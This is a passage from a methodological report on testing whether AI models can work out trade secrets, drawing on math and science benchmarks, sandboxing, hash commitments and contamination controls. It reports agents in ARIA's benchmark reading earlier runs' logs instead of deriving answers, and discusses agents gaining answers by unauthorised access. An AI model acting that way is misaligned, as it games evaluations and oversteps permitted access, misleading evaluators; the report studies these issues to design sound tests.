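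In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case, Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover about thirty-one documents the FBI had seized, which recorded the defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. He ruled this way partly because the exchanges weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including regulators.

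IPWatchdog concludes that sharing a secret with a public AI platform, without safeguards, is legally the same as disclosing it to the world. That goes further than the two cases, because Trinidad alleged no precautions and Heppner's case wasn't about trade secrets. A company with locked files, confidentiality agreements and one careless employee would have a better argument than either. But a holder who tests a secret shares it deliberately, so it could not blame a careless employee.

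A well-designed test doesn't need to send the secret at all. The model needs the question and the public material, and the answer can stay with the grader. The secret can still leak in three ways:

- The question may contain part of the answer.
- If a hosted model does the grading, its prompt contains the whole answer.
- If the holder tells the model which guess was right, the provider's logs now hold a confirmed copy.

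The holder can address the first by getting a contract or running the model itself. Having people grade offline and giving the model no feedback prevents the second and third.

Anthropic offers qualifying business customers a licence under which it does not store inputs or outputs, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also offers an addendum for "zero data retention." IPWatchdog compares such terms to a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure to protect secrecy. But it says whether these terms would qualify is an open question, and doubts that a licence alone would be enough. A court would probably also ask who had access to the system and whether the company had trained its staff. Anthropic keeps some information for abuse monitoring even under the addendum, and an opponent could point to that in court.

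Running a model on the holder's own computers avoids sending anything to a provider. It costs more in hardware and only works for models whose developers release the weights. Those models may be far weaker than the best hosted ones.

### Former secrets, and why they came out

Former secrets avoid most of this trouble. The tester picks a secret that has since appeared in a patent, a court record or a paper, and asks a model trained before then to work it out. Nobody needs a contract, and anyone can check the grading. Patent applications usually become public eighteen months after filing, so they provide a steady supply of former secrets. Court records are less useful because judges often seal the important parts.

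The test measures what an older model could do, and today's models may be able to do much more. Developers also retire old hosted models, so the tester may have to use downloaded weights. The official disclosure is not always the first one either, since a process that appears in a 2026 patent may have been on a conference slide in 2024.

Another problem is that the secrets that came out may have been easier to find than those that didn't. Rivals tend to rediscover the easy ones, and some then publish them. A company that expects rivals to reverse engineer a feature also has a reason to patent it, since a patent would still protect it afterwards. The company can keep secret whatever nobody is likely to work out.

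Testing only secrets that have already come out can greatly overstate how often a model works secrets out. Suppose an industry has 100 secrets, 30 easy to work out and 70 hard, and a model can work out 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. It would work out 31% of all the secrets. Now suppose that 40% of the easy secrets have come out, but only 10% of the hard ones. The tester can then use 12 easy secrets and 7 hard ones, and the model will work out about 54% of them.

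A tester who knew those disclosure rates could bring the result back to 31% by counting each easy secret 2.5 times (1/0.4) and each hard one 10 times (1/0.1). Nobody knows the rates for a real industry, but a large company could estimate its own by taking a list of the secrets it held in 2015, checking which have since come out, and testing the same model on those that have and those that haven't.

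Court cases may instead over-represent secrets that are hard to work out, because people have more reason to steal those. This isn't always true, since the Peppermill employee took slot machine numbers that, according to many witnesses, could have been calculated.

### First Proof

Unpublished research results resemble live secrets, since a few people know the answer and nobody else should be able to look it up. In the best-documented test of this kind, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research in February 2026. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online, in a talk or in any public forum. The mathematicians encrypted the answers on 5 February and released them on 13 February.

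Even these authors missed some leaks. One had posted a short sketch of his proof on his own homepage, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro quoted it. Another saw that the model's answer was better than hers, searched for its main idea, and found it in an older paper. A company would have at least as much trouble remembering every brochure and slide that hints at a secret.

In the authors' own trials, the models answered only two of the ten questions essentially correctly. Outside teams did better. OpenAI ran an unreleased model, and its chief scientist at first thought six proofs were probably right, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI then withdrew one of them, problem 2, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and kept the other five. Its staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, and for some problems they chose the best of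 several attempts by hand.

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked without such help. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) count six problems as solved, based on the majority opinion of the experts they consulted, who disagreed about problem 8. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia's output for problem 7 included one valid proof and one with a well-hidden fatal error. The organisers did not grade this round, so the totals depend largely on experts the companies consulted.

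If both counts are right, the two systems solved eight of the ten problems between them, but only three of those were solved by both. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that she was surprised by how different the systems' abilities were (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). A rival can try several models on the same secret, so testing only one will understate the risk.

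For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses," programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Thirty referees graded 39 solutions under code names, with two or three referees per solution. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best harness, ProofCouncil, passed on six problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed on five. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the harness's cost at about $350 a problem, compared with $12 for a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

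Referees still disagreed. On problem 8, they debated whether ProofCouncil's answer deserved rejection or major revisions. The answer relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature. The referees thought this "fact" was probably true but couldn't find it there. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers asked whether a referee would trust another expert to fix the error without checking the repair.

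The second batch also suggests that the effort a holder spent finding a secret is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI to work out. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious work, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Problem 4's author had spent about a third of his time on it for two weeks, but no system made substantial progress.

The organisers screened the candidate problems in April by trying them on several public models, which solved none of the ten that made it into the test. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper that quickly gave the answer. This screening makes sense for a test of mathematical reasoning, but in a trade secret test it would remove the secrets that courts are most likely to call readily ascertainable.

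First Proof (2026) published the results of the third batch in October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved seven in a run that cost $36 in total. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Referees could now give a wrong answer a negative score, while a blank scored zero. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five problems blank and solved three, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

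*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the batches because both the problems and the scoring changed between them. Ten problems per batch are also too few to show a trend. OpenAI's model went from five to seven out of ten, but the Wilson intervals for those scores overlap widely, at 24% to 76% and 40% to 89%.

The fifth system, Humanize, solved none of the problems. It was the only one built on a model with downloadable weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which reviewers thought was generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. The result may not carry over from mathematics to industrial problems. If it does, a company that tests live secrets on its own computers with such a model could conclude that a secret is safe when a rival with a $36 budget could work it out.

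Contracts can restrict the choice of model too. The second batch's organisers wanted zero data retention for their April trials, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms.

### Newly published results and deliberate forgetting

Results published after a model's training cutoff are the easiest items to collect in bulk. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research problems in theoretical computer science, sorts its problems by whether they first appeared online before or after each model family's assumed cutoff. These cutoffs are uncertain because developers don't always say exactly what they trained on. A paper's results may also have circulated earlier in a talk, a thesis or a draft. Published results are also selected differently from trade secrets, because people wanted to make them public.

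A tester can also be wrong about what is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found existing papers that the list's keeper, Thomas Bloom, didn't know about. Aletheia answered 13 supposedly open problems correctly in the intended sense, but *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that nine of them already had solutions in the literature.

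All these items expire, because later models may train on an answer once it is public. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes to get around this by making a model forget a known result. The tester lists everything that leads to the result, including paraphrases, intermediate steps and indirect chains of reasoning (the "forget-closure"). The tester then alters the model's weights to remove all of this, checks that the knowledge is gone, and asks the model to derive the result again from permitted starting points. One suggested pilot would remove the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a well-known method for searching text, and run the model's replacement against hidden tests.

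Yang's position paper reports no experiments. The method needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders could not use it on most leading models. Models that seem to have forgotten something can often recover it after a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt, so a model that passes the test may be remembering the answer rather than working it out. If it fails, the removal may have damaged its general ability, which is why Yang would also test the model on unrelated questions.

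A trade secret test would need a narrower forget-closure than Yang's. Removing every intermediate step makes sense for testing whether a model can create knowledge from first principles, but a rival trying to work out a coating can read the published polymer chemistry. So the tester should remove the secret and direct statements of it, and leave the public building blocks. That may be technically harder, because the secret and the building blocks are so closely connected.

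### Proving that the answer came first

If the holder of a secret announces that a model failed to find it, outsiders can't tell whether the holder changed the "right" answer after seeing the model's. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the secret before the test commits the holder to one answer without revealing it.

1. The holder puts the question, the answer and the scoring rule in a file, and adds a long random string.
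2. The holder runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one.
3. Before the test, the holder publishes the code somewhere that records the date reliably.
4. The model takes the test, and the tester saves its answers.
5. The holder gives the original file to the grader, who runs it through the same function. If the codes match, the answer existed in that form before the test.

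To cheat, the holder would need two files with different answers and the same code. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts (a 39-digit number), far more than any computer can make.

The random string matters because many trade secrets are short. For example, there are about 4.8 trillion possible curing schedules with three temperatures between 60°C and 200°C and three times of up to 120 minutes, all in whole numbers. If the file had a predictable layout and no random string, a rival could hash every possible schedule and look for the published code. At ten billion hashes a second, which good graphics hardware can reach, this would take about eight minutes.

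A hash doesn't show that the answer is correct or that the model had never seen it. *A Proof of the Third and Cubic Borwein Conjectures* (2026), a mathematics paper that comes with a list of SHA-256 codes for its files, states that the list identifies the files but does not certify the reasoning. A dishonest holder could also publish fifty codes for fifty different answers and later reveal only the convenient one. The holder should therefore publish a single numbered list with one code per secret, which also allows one file to be revealed without the rest.

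First Proof encrypted its answers instead, which worked well because the authors meant to release them a week later. A hash is safer for a live secret because an encrypted file is a complete copy of the secret that anyone who gets the key can read. With a hash, the holder can show the original file to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement without publishing it.

### How the question gives away the answer

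It is hard to write a good question about a secret without revealing some of it. The question "What three-stage curing schedule stops this coating from clouding?" reveals that the problem is clouding and that the answer is a curing schedule with three stages. Without these hints, a rival might have spent months looking at the ingredients instead.

First Proof shows how much a few words can give away. One question in the second batch asked whether a certain mathematical object was "contractible", that is, could be shrunk to a point. The question's authors had spent two or three hours trying to prove part of this before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately. Being told "Show that the object is not contractible" would have saved them those hours. On another question, one system spent its whole attempt arguing for the wrong answer. The organisers also publish a short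 statement from each author about the solution, and one of these says that the structure the question asked about exists. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* removed those statements before rerunning the third batch on another system.

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) measured how hints affect predictions. It asked four models without internet access to predict the findings of 45 recent materials science papers. The models saw only the topic and research question at the first stage, then also the null hypothesis (that the treatment under study makes no difference) at the second, and the experimental procedure as well at the third. GPT-5 compared the predictions with the real findings claim by claim, and the researchers computed an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong claims.

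Scores generally rose with each stage. The null hypothesis helped more than the procedure did, probably because a null hypothesis mentions the things that turned out to matter. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 when given only the topic and question.

That result probably overstates how well an outsider could work out a materials secret. GPT-5 extracted each research question from the finished paper after extracting the hypothesis and the procedure, so even the barest prompt was written with access to the outcome of the work. The scoring also rewards getting the general relationship right, whereas a trade secret may consist entirely of a specific value, such as the best level of a treatment. For a paper on treating plant fibres to strengthen a plastic, GPT-5.4 predicted the main relationships but added a best treatment level that the paper did not report.

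A trade secret test can borrow the stages. For the lens coating, the prompts might be:

1. How can a manufacturer make this coating hard without clouding it?
2. What curing schedule does that?
3. What three-stage curing schedule does that?
4. What three-stage schedule does that, if the second stage is cooler than the first?

The tester runs each prompt in a fresh session, so that nothing carries over, and reports its reproduction rate. The relevant rate is for the prompt that matches what a real rival would know. If a rival could see under a microscope that the maker cured the finished lens in three steps, the third prompt is fair; otherwise, the first or second is.

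Someone who doesn't know the secret should write the first prompt from the product and its published description. Someone who does know it can then check that the question has a definite answer. The tester can give the question to a few people outside the field, without any sources. If they do much better than chance, the wording reveals the answer.

### A sampling plan

The plan proposed here covers five classes of secret, because a model that is good at working out one class may be very bad at another. This plan, too, has no published precedent.

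| Class | Example from an invented lens maker | Where to find items | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Ingredients and proportions of the coating | Live secrets, later patents | Patents often give ranges, not the recipe in use |
| Process settings | Curing temperatures and times | Live secrets, unpublished trials | Other settings may work as well |
| Algorithms | Software that spots coating defects in photographs | Private code, papers published after the cutoff | Many different programs can do the same job |
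| Compilations | Opticians likely to change supplier | Live secrets | The list goes out of date |
| Knowledge of what fails | Additives that crack the coating after a year | Live secrets, laboratory notebooks | Papers and patents seldom report failures |

Forty secrets per class, or 200 in all, would give each class a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Testing more secrets usually helps more than repeating attempts at the same ones, because repeated attempts at a secret tend to have the same result. In *TCSAlgBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of the problems in one run and 13.8% in at least one of ten runs. If every problem had been equally hard, ten runs would have solved about 45%.

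The secrets should come from at least ten holders, with no more than four per class from any one holder. The tester should draw them at random from each holder's internal list, because even honest holders will choose badly if they pick the secrets themselves. Nobody should remove a secret because a model solved it in a trial run.

Half of the 200 could be live secrets and half substitutes, with the same mix of classes in each half. If a model worked out 30% of the live secrets and 50% of the substitutes, the tester would know roughly how much results on substitutes overstate success on live secrets, and could allow for this in later tests that use only substitutes. With 100 secrets in each half, the margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 13 points. Within a single class, with 20 secrets in each half, it would be about 30 points, too wide to be of much use.

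Secrets about what fails need a different kind of question, because "What doesn't work?" has endless correct answers, almost all worthless. The tester could instead list ten plausible additives, including four that the holder knows will crack the coating, and ask the model to name those four. A random guess has a 1 in 210 chance of getting all four right. However, the list itself is a hint, because a rival wouldn't know which ten additives to consider, and sending it to a hosted model reveals to the provider what the holder has been trying.

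## Running the test so that it measures derivation

The tester also has to make sure that the model works out the answer instead of finding it. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured how much difference this makes in mathematics, using 40 problems that all had published solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol solved 27 of them when it could search the live web, but only 7 when it could not search at all.

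The procedure proposed here has six steps: isolating the model, fixing its sources, setting its budgets, logging every page it fetches, repeating the runs and excluding contaminated items. OpenFrontiers (October 2026) included all of these steps except repeating the runs. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure on trade secrets.

### The OpenFrontiers problems

All 40 problems were publicly open at the start of 2026, and mathematicians or AI systems solved them between January and September. Yao and colleagues added ten problems they believed were still open. If an agent appeared to solve one of those, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the problem statement.

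Each problem is a statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agent had to submit a Lean proof, and two separate checking programs had to accept it. An answer of "yes" or "no" without a proof received no credit, because a guess would be right half the time. The researchers tested seven models: two from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and four with downloadable weights.

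### Isolating the model

Each attempt ran in a new sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer that held one problem, the proof-checking software and a few Python libraries. The agent's commands could not reach the internet. The researchers kept the solutions and grading files elsewhere, gave the problems meaningless code names, and deleted lines that would show whether anyone had solved them.

With a hosted model, a tester can isolate only the tools. Some developers let their models search the web from the developers' own servers, which would bypass the sandbox. Yao and colleagues therefore sent every request through a gateway that removed those search tools, except in tests that allowed live web access.

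Records of earlier test runs can also leak answers. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, saw this with an agent called Albert. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five invented worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causation. In each world, Albert has to find about five hidden rules by running simulated experiments. The rules deliberately differ from those on Earth, so a model can't recall them from its training data. But in early runs, some agents could see logs or working folders from previous attempts, and they sometimes tried to read those instead of rediscovering the rules.

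Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as moral cheating, since old logs are useful evidence for anyone trying to solve the problem, but it still spoils the measurement. If one run finds a rule and nine later runs copy it, the tester counts ten successes, though only one run derived the rule. ARIA responded by sandboxing each run and restricting what agents could remember between runs. In a trade secret test, the tester should also switch off any feature that lets a hosted model remember earlier conversations, and keep the holder's notes off the machine that runs the agent.

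### Fixing the sources

OpenFrontiers tested every model closed-book, with frozen retrieval and on the live web. Frozen retrieval took the most care to set up. The researchers chose 6 January 2026 as the cut-off, a week before the earliest solution they had found. Agents could search a preprint archive, Wikipedia, an index of scholarly papers and question-and-answer sites for mathematicians. If a page had changed since the cut-off, the system showed the last version from before that date. Because search engines index current pages, the system also checked every search result against the old text.

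Patents keep dated versions this well, but few other industrial sources do. A supplier may change a data sheet without telling anyone. For a former secret, the tester may have to rely on saved copies from a web archive and leave out anything undated. A live secret is easier to test in this respect because there is no official disclosure to exclude. The tester can copy all the sources on one day and give the same copy to every model and human participant.

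Searching the older literature barely helped the agents. After the researchers removed contaminated items, agents with this frozen retrieval beat closed-book agents in two of fourteen comparisons and did worse in three. One reason may be that models have already memorised much of the published mathematics. Industrial secrets are probably different, since few models will have memorised a particular supplier's data sheets. If so, a tester who runs only the closed-book condition would miss most of what a model could assemble.

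### Budgets, and agents that stop early

Every attempt had a limit of three hours, five processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Many agents used almost none of this. In the closed-book condition, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped after about 20 seconds and GPT-6.1-sol after about three minutes.

The researchers then ran the test again and told the agents to continue. Whenever an agent stopped without a proof that passed a preliminary check, a program resumed the session with a message that gave the time left and suggested work to try. This went on until a proof passed, the time ran out or the agent stalled.

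| Model | Closed-book, agent decides when to stop | Closed-book, told to continue | Live web, agent decides when to stop | Live web, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

A tester who accepted the model's first decision to stop would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not solve any of these problems without searching. A rival who really wants a secret will tell the model to keep going, so the test should do the same. Even when told to continue, Claude Sonnet 5.5 stalled in 41 of its 50 closed-book attempts, mostly repeating that no progress was possible. The models with downloadable weights tended to work longer without being told, and telling them to continue changed their closed-book scores by at most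 two problems.

The message that tells an agent to continue should be the same for every model, and the tester should write it before seeing any answers. Otherwise, someone who knows the secret may be more encouraging when the model is getting close. OpenFrontiers avoided this problem because a computer could check whether a proof was valid without looking at the known solution. A coating recipe can't be checked this way, so the program can't tell when the agent has succeeded. The simplest solution is to make every agent use its whole budget and then submit its best answers.

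The tester should cap spending as well as time in a trade secret test. Three hours of one model can cost much more than three hours of another, and a busy server gets less done in the same time. The threshold already includes a figure for the spending cap.

### Reading the logs

In the live-web condition, the researchers recorded every address that an agent fetched and compared it with a list of pages where they had found solutions. Agents succeeded in 181 live-web attempts across all seven models, with and without the instruction to continue. In 167 of those attempts, or 92%, the agent had fetched a published solution. The other 14 might be real derivations, but the agents might also have found copies that weren't on the list.

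Problem 152 on the Erdős list shows the pattern. A Google DeepMind system had already solved it, and a computer-checkable proof had been public since April. Agents working closed-book or with frozen retrieval failed in all 28 attempts. With access to the live web, agents solved it in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's web page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

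The logs also help explain an odd result among the ten problems listed as open. Three live-web runs each produced a proof of one of these problems that both checkers accepted. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem that had no published solution, so someone had apparently already solved at least one of the ten, and the benchmark's list had not been updated.

With a live secret, the tester has no list of pages that contain the answer, so after each success someone who knows the secret has to check the fetched pages for it. The success counts as assembly or derivation if the model combined parts from, say, four pages, but not if a single page disclosed the whole secret. In that case the model has found a leak, which the holder will want to know about. This test follows Graves's distinction between information that is generally known and information that is readily ascertainable.

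Testers can't tell from logs what a model memorized in training. If a model gives a complete closed-book answer within the first minute and shows no calculations, that looks more like recall than derivation. This is only a hint, because a hosted model may do much of its reasoning where the tester can't see it.

### How many times to repeat

OpenFrontiers gave each model one attempt per problem in each condition, so chance could have a large effect on the results. GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, solved two problems closed-book when it could choose when to stop, and none when told to continue. That difference is probably due to chance, since more time is unlikely to have made the model worse.

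Repeats make the overall reproduction rate only a little more precise, which is why the sampling plan favours more secrets over more runs. Suppose a tester has k secrets and runs the model n times on each. If μ is the average chance of success and τ² is the variance of that chance from one secret to the next, the variance of the measured rate is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{kn}$$

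Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In a hypothetical class with an average success rate of 30% and τ² = 0.15, most secrets are either easy or nearly impossible for the model. With 40 secrets and one run each, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Five runs on each secret would reduce it to about 12, while using the same 200 runs on 200 different secrets would reduce it to about 6.

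Repeating the test on each secret is still useful because a holder wants to know about particular secrets, and one failed run is weak evidence that a secret is safe. Five fresh sessions per secret would roughly separate the secrets a model works out reliably from those it works out occasionally.

The tester should report the average score across repeated runs as well as the best one. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept only the highest score. That score estimates what a user could get by running the model three times and choosing the best answer, but a rival often wouldn't know which answer was best.

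### Excluding contaminated items

A model may have been trained on a solution even if the solution was published after the model's training cutoff. A developer may have a solution from an older model long before publishing it, and could train its next model on that work in the meantime. Outsiders can't check whether it did. In OpenFrontiers, OpenAI's own models had produced the key mathematics for 21 of the 40 solutions. Yao and colleagues therefore treat a model as having in effect seen any solution that came from the same developer's systems, whatever the publication date.

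For GPT-6.1-sol, this rule removed 21 problems. Another four went because their solutions had appeared by 30 June 2026, the model's assumed cutoff. That left 15. These are its results when told to continue:

| Access to sources | All 40 problems | The 15 left after exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 7 (18%) | 4 (27%) |
| Frozen retrieval | 5 (13%) | 3 (20%) |
| Live web | 27 (68%) | 12 (80%) |

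The best estimate of how often GPT-6.1-sol can derive such a result unaided is therefore 4 out of 15, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 52%. Using 27 out of 40 would greatly overstate the rate, but 4 out of 15 is too imprecise to distinguish a model that solves one problem in nine from one that solves half.

The closed-book rate rose after the exclusions because GPT-6.1-sol had solved only 3 of the 25 excluded problems (12%), although these were the ones it was most likely to have seen. It may not have learned the solutions. The excluded problems may also have been harder, since many were well-known conjectures. The numbers are too small to separate the two explanations.

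Excluding problems by date also leaves the fewest for the newest models, which matter most to a forecaster. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out on 10 September. Its developer had given no cutoff, so the researchers used the release date, which left only five problems. Live secrets avoid this shortage as long as nobody has shown them to the model's developer.

An AI company's own training methods need the same exclusion, since its models may have learned about them from internal documents. Any secret that a company developed with a hosted model's help needs it too. If a lens maker's chemists used Claude to plan their curing trials, the tester should leave that secret out of the main score for later Anthropic models and test it on other developers' models instead. A contract that forbids training on the company's data lowers the risk that later models have learned the secret, but the tester would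 have to trust that the developer complied.

### Answers obtained without permission

An agent may also get the answer by accessing something without permission, such as a private account, a protected file or a part of the test system that the tester had closed off. Such a run should count as a failure even if the answer is right, because the test should measure only what someone can reach lawfully.

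A run in which the model gets the secret by unauthorised access should count as a failure and stay in the total. Suppose a model derives 12 of 40 invented secrets and gets another 4 by unauthorised access. Its reproduction rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. Dropping the four runs would raise the rate to 12 out of 36, or 33%, and repeating them would give the model extra chances to succeed.

The old logs at ARIA were a different matter, because the tester had left them in view. The fair remedy for that kind of mistake is to discard the affected runs, fix the setup and rerun the test.

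Counting unauthorised access as failure may understate an agent's ability, because an agent that got the answer improperly might have derived it if that route had been closed. The tester should publish the number of such runs next to the success rate. The instructions should list what the agent may use. If the agent goes beyond the list, the tester should stop the run immediately and tell the owner of any system the agent entered. Large-scale scraping of open websites, as in *Compulife*, is harder to classify, so a lawyer should decide those cases without knowing whether the agent's answer was correct.

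### How far mathematics can stand in for industrial secrets

OpenFrontiers is a useful model of how to run the test, but its scores don't transfer directly to trade secrets. The biggest difference is in how answers are checked. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that a computer can verify a formal proof unambiguously, whereas most sciences require experiments, which can go no faster than the cells or chemical reactions involved. Checking a coating, for example, can take months of ageing tests.

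Some industrial secrets can't be derived by reasoning alone. A theorem can in principle be proved from its definitions and axioms, but finding out which of ten additives fails after a year requires testing them. If only the secret's holder has done that test, even a perfect reasoner would have to repeat it. Google DeepMind says that models also lack the unwritten know-how of skilled workers, though it thinks written instructions for agents can pass on some of it.

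OpenFrontiers also gives the agent an exact target. A rival who wants to improve a coating usually doesn't know what the holder discovered, or whether there is anything to discover.

Other differences make mathematics a harder test. Specialists had tried and failed to solve many of these problems, while a typical process setting may be secret only because no outsider has looked for it. In the closed-book and frozen-retrieval conditions, 44 of the seven models' 53 successes were on three problems, all of which people had solved with short constructions. Of the 21 problems that the researchers rated most important, the agents solved only one, and only one time. A class of trade secrets with many short solutions could therefore have a far higher reproduction rate than 27%.

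Mathematics is probably a reasonable stand-in for secret algorithms, which a computer can often check, and a reasonable way to compare one model with another. It is a poor stand-in for process settings and for knowledge of what fails.

ARIA's second test, the Alloy Benchmark, is closer to the task of working out a secret formula. The agent adjusts the amounts of 40 imaginary compounds to make the best material. Each simulated experiment returns imprecise readings of conductivity, hardness, heat stability and corrosion resistance. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, but each one after that lowers the score. A mixture can look excellent because of one lucky reading, so a careful agent tests it again.

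When the models could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. At a hypothetical $50 per experiment, a run would cost about $7,950 for Gemini 3.1 and $1,750 for GPT-5.4. With a budget of $2,000 per secret, GPT-5.4 would usually finish and Gemini 3.1 would usually run out of money. A tester who ignored the cost of experiments might therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

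The compounds in ARIA's tests are imaginary, so knowing real chemistry doesn't help and there is no literature to search. The tests therefore measure skill at experimenting but leave out most of what a rival would get from public sources. Results in the invented worlds also varied widely by subject. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than GPT-5.5 on cause and effect. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

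### The Imperial College test

A case from biology is closer to an industrial secret, because the answer came from years of laboratory work and the researchers who had it ran the test. The case concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying how cf-PICIs reach so many species of bacteria. They found that cf-PICIs take tails from various phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and use them to get into new hosts.

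The team had not published this when Google asked it to try Co-Scientist, a system of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Levey explains in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the researchers chose a question they had already answered because checking a new answer might take years. Penadés gave the system a short prompt, according to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*.

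Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top one was the team's own. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

But part of the answer was already public. Co-Scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the team that described how this family of DNA elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", according to a New Scientist article quoted in a reader's comment under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025). At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later found that they could also pick up tails outside cells. Co-Scientist may have made the final step because it overlooked the supposed limitation that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that everything was already published in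 separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) says that the system reached the hypothesis independently, with "only minimal background information". But a single paper can count as minimal background and still contain most of the answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the experiment itself, reports that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories. This is better evidence for the system, because it would be hard to explain if the system had only repeated the 2023 paper.

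The hint in the earlier paper should not reassure a trade secret holder much, because rivals can read old papers too, and combining them could make a secret readily ascertainable. The case is strong evidence that a model could already assemble an unpublished result from public pieces in 2024, when Penadés ran the test with models that are now well out of date.

The Co-Scientist result is much weaker as a measurement. The system could search the web and use private documents that people submitted by hand, so we can't tell from the published accounts how much help it had finding the right paper. The people who wrote the question knew the answer when they wrote it. They also knew which of the five hypotheses was right, whereas a rival might have had to test several in the laboratory. As with the Nth Country Experiment, one success can't show how often the system would succeed.

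### The disputed enzyme discovery

Penadés could get a simple answer by asking Google. A dispute that began in September 2026 is harder to settle because the holder of the unpublished result had been sharing it with the model for years.

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in phages. It consists of a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. It resembles the system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but nobody has yet established what it does. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and identified this one after about 21 hours. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's scientists had asked for "interesting new examples" of the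 enzyme, and the agents picked out 3,500 candidates and cut them to 20. Anthropic said that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. The group had not published its findings but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told the New York Times he feared Anthropic had trained later models on this work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

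No public evidence shows that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre says his group analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves, so the two groups could well have noticed the same pattern independently. If so, the case is bad news for holders of secrets, because a large group of agents could reach in a day a finding from a four-year research project.

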